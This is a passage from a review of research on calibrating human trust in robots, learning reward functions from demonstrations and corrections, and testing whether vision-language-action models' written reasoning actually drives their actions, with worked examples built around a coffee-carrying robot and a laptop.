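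Nayyar (2020) points out that explanations might persuade people to follow an evacuation robot, but might also slow them down. If the robot is pointing to a blocked exit, a more persuasive explanation is more dangerous, yet it would look better in a study that counted only how many people followed the robot.

More recently, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to measure how reliable a robot seems to people. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot’s Perceived Reliability*, they had people bet on the robot instead of just rating it. Their study is about failures, not explanations. None of these experiments gave people a convincing but false explanation and then observed whether they relied on the robot more. That test is becoming more important because a language model can explain a failure fluently and get the cause wrong.

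### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the displays is how closely they track the robot's mistakes. In the building search, the robot's confidence tended to fall when it was wrong. But after two careless demonstrations, the coffee robot would be highly confident in the scenes where it would fail, and its display would accurately report that confidence. A confidence display helps people calibrate their trust only if it is high when the robot is right about what they want and low when it is wrong.

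Trust also depends on whether people see failures and whether those failures resemble later ones. A wrong move in Pong lowered people's trust in the policy because they could expect it to make the same move again. In the medicine-bottle study, every group saw a failure, yet the groups that saw the robot's plan still trusted it more. People may have thought the evacuation robot's wrong turn had little to do with finding an exit. The coffee robot's teacher would learn a lot about whether it avoids laptops from seeing it pass close to the keyboard once, but little from seeing it drop a spoon.

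Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how researchers measured trust. Judged by ratings alone, the explanations in the building search produced overtrust and the confidence display for operators had no effect, but both improved people's decisions. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that people's trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance, so a person who steered badly might give the robot a low rating even if it had worked well.

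People may also be unaware that their trust has changed. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised a robot while doing another task. An explanation affected their behaviour at first, but the effect faded over several trials, and their survey answers did not reflect the change.

How people behave with a robot can also be a misleading sign of how much they trust it. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Salem and colleagues in which people complied with an incompetent robot when the consequences were fairly trivial. Someone who lets a robot carry an empty cup past an old keyboard may not mind what happens, whether or not they trust the robot.

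### A checklist for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to know whether a display improves calibration can work through these steps:

1. Run the robot without participants first, and record how often it succeeds in each kind of scene. Without these figures, nobody can say whether leaving it alone 70% of the time is too much or too little.
2. Include failures that the display warns about and failures that happen while the robot is confident. A test with only the first kind will make the display look safer than it is.
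3. Make both mistakes costly. Participants could lose a little time whenever they supervise and more whenever an unsupervised robot spills something.
4. Let people decide in each scene whether to leave the robot alone. Report how many of its successes and how many of its failures they left to it, as well as the total number of unsupervised failures. The gap can improve while that total gets worse.
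5. Besides the control group without a display, include a group whose display has its confidence values shuffled between scenes, and tell them afterwards. If the shuffled display raises reliance as much as the real one, people are responding to the fact that there is a display, not to what it shows.
6. Ask for ratings several times during the test, not just at the end, and compare them with what people did. Desai and colleagues warn that a rating after the whole run hides how trust changed along the way.
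7. Continue for long enough that the novelty wears off, and vary when the robot first fails. Yanco reports that early drops in reliability affect trust differently from later ones.
8. Recreate the conditions of real use, including time pressure and other tasks. A teacher who studies a confidence display carefully in a quiet laboratory may not look at it while she is answering the phone.
9. Repeat the test after the robot has learned something new. A correction may make it reliable near laptops but less reliable elsewhere, and the teacher may still be relying on what she knew about the old version.

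## What happens when the learned objective is too complex to show

The coffee robot is unusually easy to explain because it has only one or two doubtful weights. A robot that tidies a whole kitchen would need many more features, and its designer would probably forget some. If the robot runs on a large neural network, it may have no list of feature weights at all.

### More features than a person can check

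If each of four features may be clear or unclear to the robot, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of unclear features. With 20 features, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Only the robot's software has to search these sets. The teacher may have to judge how each feature trades off against the others, which means comparing 6 pairs with four features and 190 pairs with 20.

Merker and colleagues warn that a long list of candidate features, only a few of which matter, overloads people and makes their feedback worse. In the 2022 experiments on explaining reward functions, people understood longer reward functions less well and reported a higher workload.

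The language model in the May 2026 method shortens the list by removing features that seem irrelevant to the task. A robot could shorten it further for a particular scene, because its choice between two routes depends only on

reward difference = Σ weight × (feature's value on one route − its value on the other)

A feature with the same value on both routes contributes nothing to the choice between them, however large its weight. With the laptop near the path and w = 2, the detour's extra length contributes −0.3 and its extra clearance +0.6. If the other 18 features are equal on both routes, these two numbers fully explain the detour. But this explanation applies only to this desk, and at the next desk one of the other 18 features may determine the route.

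Grouping features gives a more general picture, but it can hide a mistake. Suppose "keeps drinks away from electronics" stands for weights of 2 for the laptop, 2 for the phone and 0 for the keyboard. If a detour adds as much length as clearance, the robot should take it when the weight is above 1. A teacher who sees only the average weight, 1.33, will expect detours around all three objects, but the robot will carry coffee straight past the keyboard. Software should group features only when their weights lead to the same routes. Otherwise it should name the exception, as in "keeps drinks away from electronics, except keyboards", so that the teacher knows what to correct.

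Habibian and colleagues list as an open challenge how to find representations that are intuitive, interpretable and comprehensive. If the learned objective has 20 features, it is hard to show them all on one screen in an intuitive way. A reasonable compromise is to show a short summary and let the teacher open the full list.

### When the robot lacks the concept

A summary of what the robot has learned can't include a feature the robot doesn't measure. Suppose the teacher wants to keep hot coffee away from her lap, but the robot measures only the length of its path and its distance from the laptop. Bayes' rule won't reveal that her lap is missing, because it only divides the robot's belief among the reward functions it already considers.

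Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect the problem by having the robot infer β, which designers usually fix in advance, along with the weights. If the teacher's behaviour looks nearly random under every reward function the robot considers, the robot may lack the feature she cares about.

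Suppose the straight route passes near the laptop, and both the straight route and the detour pass over the teacher's lap. She guides the arm around the back of her chair instead. The table shows how probable each route is under the noisily rational model.

| Route | Length | Clearance from laptop | w = 0, β = 5 | w = 2, β = 5 | Either weight, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 m | 0.1 m | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
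| Detour | 1.3 m | 0.4 m | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Behind the chair | 1.8 m | 0.1 m | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.33 |

A robot that always assumes β = 5 raises its belief that the laptop doesn't matter from 0.50 to 0.82, because the teacher's choice, which had nothing to do with the laptop, is slightly less improbable under w = 0. If the robot instead starts by considering β = 0 and β = 5 equally likely, it becomes 97% sure that β = 0, and its belief about the laptop stays at about 51/49.

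Doubling every weight and halving β gives the same probabilities, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights before they compare values of β. In their examples, the robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. From a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest β. From a real person's less steady demonstration, it inferred the same weights but a lower β. When the simulated demonstrator kept the cup away from a person's body, which the robot had no feature for, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest β.

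This calculation is too slow for someone who pushes a moving arm. For pushes, the software works out the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose the robot represents only height above the table, and the teacher pushes with a force of 5 units to straighten a tilted mug. Her push also lowers the mug slightly. A downward push of 3 units would have lowered it by the same amount, so the difference between the squared forces is 25 − 9 = 16. If she had been trying to lower the mug, and 4.9 units would have been enough, the difference would be about 1 and β would be about 16 times as high.

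In the paper's illustration, a robot with a fixed β wrongly changed the weight it gave to height after pushes meant to keep the mug upright, and its motion began to oscillate. The robot that estimated β largely avoided this. It still did not learn to keep the mug upright, because a low β shows only that something may be missing.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then discard the input or stop and ask for clarification. During a lesson, asking is better, because a teacher whose pushes have no effect will probably push harder. The robot could say, "I can't explain that route by its length or by the laptop. What were you avoiding?"

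A clumsy demonstration can also produce a low β, and a missing feature does not always lower β. If the teacher takes the detour to protect a phone lying beside the laptop, for example, w = 2 still explains her choice. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as robots consider more kinds of objective, because one of them will usually fit. Only varied input will then reveal the missing feature. Adding features to the robot's list therefore makes the list harder to show and any features still missing harder to detect.

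Once a missing feature has been identified, the teacher can teach it separately from the task. She could hold the cup near her lap, move it steadily away, and tell the robot that each position is better than the one before. Ten positions give 45 ordered pairs, which software could use to train a small network that scores closeness to her lap. The robot then only needs to learn a weight for that score. She should repeat the movement in several directions, because from a single movement to the left, the network might learn that left is better. She should also check the new feature in a preview with her chair in a different place.

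### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a robot with all the right features may be unable to identify the right weights. Larian and colleagues describe this with an idea from a 2019 paper by Brown and Niekum, *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the set of all weights for which that policy is the best one. A list of weights θ belongs to it if, for every situation and every alternative action,

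θ · (expected features after the policy's action − expected features after the alternative) ≥ 0

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since the overall size of the weights doesn't affect the robot's choices. It is dangerous when two sets of weights lead to the same choices at the desk where the teacher gives her lesson but different choices elsewhere.

Brown and Niekum looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that conveys everything one environment can reveal about a reward. This is a set-cover problem, where the aim is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Here the items are the inequalities above, and each demonstration covers the ones it conveys. Suppose there are six inequalities, and demonstration A conveys 1, 2 and 3, B conveys 3 and 4, C conveys 4, 5 and 6, and D conveys 1 and 6. A greedy search first picks a demonstration that covers the most inequalities, such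 as A, and then the one that adds the most new ones, which is C. Together A and C cover all six, so B and D are unnecessary.

Covering every inequality still does not guarantee unique weights. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. At the original desk, if every route has the same clearance, every comparison between routes multiplies w by zero, so no feedback can reveal w.

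The general proof uses a change to the weights that does not affect any comparison in the first environment but is large enough to reverse a preference in the second.

The kind of feedback also affects how precisely the robot can learn the weights. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of paths narrow down the weights more than demonstrations do, because comparisons can also rank two bad paths. With only five pieces of feedback in a small simulated world, demonstrations narrowed down the weights more, because each demonstration implies that the chosen path is better than many alternatives, while a comparison covers only two paths.

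Larian and colleagues run the greedy search twice, first to pick environments that together can reveal all the inequalities, then to pick feedback within them. They tried this in two kinds of simulated grid world, with 50 layouts of each, and kept ten of each for testing. The learned rewards had zero regret on the unseen layouts of the first kind and almost zero on those of the second. Rewards learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback had more regret in both.

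Random feedback came from more layouts on average (7.1 against 5.5 for demonstrations in the second world), so the number of layouts alone did not explain the result. The layouts had to reveal different things about the reward. However, the simulated teacher knew the true reward and never made a mistake, and noisy human feedback remains future work.

A real robot doesn't know the true reward, but it can calculate which features vary between the routes available at a desk. If clearance doesn't vary, the robot should ask the teacher to move the laptop. If she can't, it should show a range of possible weights instead of a single number, along with a scene where the two ends of the range lead to different routes.

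### Probing a neural reward model

A neural reward model also scores behaviour, but its score may come from millions of internal numbers, none of which stands for "distance from the laptop". An evaluator can still test what affects the score, because the model can score any route.

Suppose the model scores the straight route 0.71 and the detour 0.64. The evaluator moves the laptop to the far end of the desk and scores both routes again. If neither score changes, the laptop's position had no effect on them in this scene. If the straight route rises to 0.80, something in the original scene had lowered its score. That might have been the nearby laptop or just a dark shape in the middle of the picture. Replacing the laptop with a black notebook would help distinguish the two.

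Like Peng and colleagues' counterfactuals, this test finds only the concepts that someone thinks to change. Testing objects one at a time also misses combinations, and 20 objects that may each be present or absent again have over a million combinations.

### Does a robot's written reasoning drive its actions?

Many vision-language-action models learn by imitating demonstrations and have no explicit objective, so there is no reward to probe. Some write out their reasoning before they act. A teacher might read, "The laptop is in the way, so I will go around it," and assume this is why the arm takes the detour.

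The explanation is faithful only if it reports what produced the behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness from whether the reasoning improves performance, and points out that reasoning can match the action without causing it. For example, the arm may take the detour because every demonstration curved to the left, while another part of the network produces a plausible sentence about the laptop. If someone removes the laptop and the arm still takes the detour, the laptop was not the reason.

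One study tested driving models by editing hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 road scenes. An AI judge then checked whether each model's written reasoning and planned path both responded properly to the hazard, and for the same reason. The best model, which the researchers had trained for consistent reasoning, did so in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model. Another model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

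If each model responded once per scene, the difference between the best two is about five scenes against three, which is weak evidence that the training helped. The models were also not trained on AI-generated images, and the researchers treat the scores only as a rough indication. But all the scores are too low to justify relying on these models' reasoning in unusual situations.

Another test, described in *Fast ECoT* (2025), makes the model act after only the first few reasoning steps and compares that action with the one it takes after completing its reasoning. A large difference suggests that the remaining steps matter. The difference was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning at all, which suggests that it could often choose much the same action without writing any reasoning.

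### Correcting the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the robot moves differently. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before each group of ten small movements. In ten simulated tabletop tasks, they gave it wrong instructions, such as to turn on the cream cheese box instead of the stove. In one condition they let it reason from the wrong instruction, and in the other they replaced its reasoning with what it would have written after the correct instruction.

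The correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, and success improved in all ten tasks. The rate was still 38.0 points lower than with correct instructions, so the reasoning recovered about 56% of the loss. The reasoning text clearly influenced the robot's actions, but other factors did too, probably including the wrong instruction, which the model could still read.

These tasks suited the test because all ten shared the same scene, so the robot could tell which one to do only from language. The correct text also came from the model itself and was updated throughout the task, which no teacher could do by hand. Trinh and colleagues cite more practical evidence from Zawalski and colleagues, who rewrote another model's reasoning once per attempt, based on human feedback. Success on that model's hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

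Better reasoning does not always help, even in the same model. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (October 2026), Karnik, Lee and colleagues tested software that corrects a model's reasoning as it writes. After each word or part of a word, a second network estimates how likely the finished reasoning is to be correct. When the estimate is too low, the software favours continuations that the network rates more highly.

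| Model | What the reasoning was about | Correct before | Correct after | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving scene and manoeuvre | 75.9% | 90.0% | 30.4% fewer collisions in difficult scenes |
| DeepThinkVLA | Whether it had grasped the object | 69.3% | 90.2% | Task success largely unchanged |
| DeepThinkVLA | What to do next | 68.8% | 85.9% | Task success largely unchanged |

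The last two rows come from the same set of attempts. Karnik and colleagues conclude that designers need to test separately whether they can correct a model's reasoning and whether its actions then change as intended. In one example, correcting the false statement in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning that it was holding the cream cheese barely changed its next movements. In another, the driving model had detected a green light for traffic going straight, but it was turning left and its own arrow was yellow. With corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop.

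The two studies of DeepThinkVLA don't necessarily conflict. Trinh and colleagues supplied the name of the right object when the instruction was wrong, so the text contained information the robot needed. Karnik and colleagues corrected the reasoning in tasks with the usual instructions, where the robot may already have had enough information from the camera and the instruction. They also note that the earlier study found the model's actions sensitive to the objects named in its reasoning, but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps.

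A teacher using a model like this is therefore more likely to succeed by changing "cup" to "bowl" than by adding "around the back of the laptop", although only the second edit would protect her laptop. Both studies tested this model in simulation, and other models may respond differently. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning can make stronger models perform worse.

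### Changing concepts inside the network

Some researchers try to change a model's internal activity directly. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that many neurons in these models still represent recognisable concepts, such as "slow", after training for robot control. Changing the activity linked to "slow" changed the robot's motion without retraining.

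A designer could turn this into a "slower" control for the teacher, which would be useful when the cup is full. It would not show her why the robot had moved too fast, and there may be no equally clear concept for "keep drinks away from my laptop". The change also lasts only while the software keeps applying it, so the robot does not learn a new preference.

Other work looks for where in the network particular information affects the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies how two robot models process altered instructions, using activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another to see what changes. It also describes a study of five models by Grant and colleagues, who averaged a model's internal activity over all the pieces of its input. The averaged activity could be reconstructed very accurately, but it had lost information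 the robot needed to act. A summary of a network's concepts could likewise look accurate but omit whatever makes the arm pass close to the laptop.

### What a teacher can still correct

If the robot's explanation isn't faithful, the teacher can still correct the robot's behavior by rejecting a previewed motion or demonstrating the detour. But she can't use the explanation to decide which demonstration the robot needs. She should therefore vary the scene more than she otherwise would, moving the laptop, the cup and the coaster separately, so that the robot is less likely to learn the detour as a habit unrelated to the laptop.

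She may also be able to make the robot act on a written plan that its network would otherwise not follow. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a model's plan and the outcome of its actions a "faithfulness gap". Karnik and colleagues report that their method reduces this gap by generating several candidate actions and selecting those that follow the plan. If one candidate in four takes the detour, and the candidates are independent, a set of eight will include at least one detour about 90% of the time. If the model never generates a detour, she will have to demonstrate one.

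For something as important as her laptop, a rule outside the network is safer. The software that controls the arm can block any motion that brings an open cup within 20 cm of the laptop, whatever explanation the model generates. The rule depends on reliable estimates of where the laptop is and whether the cup is open, but she can check both on a camera image before the arm moves.
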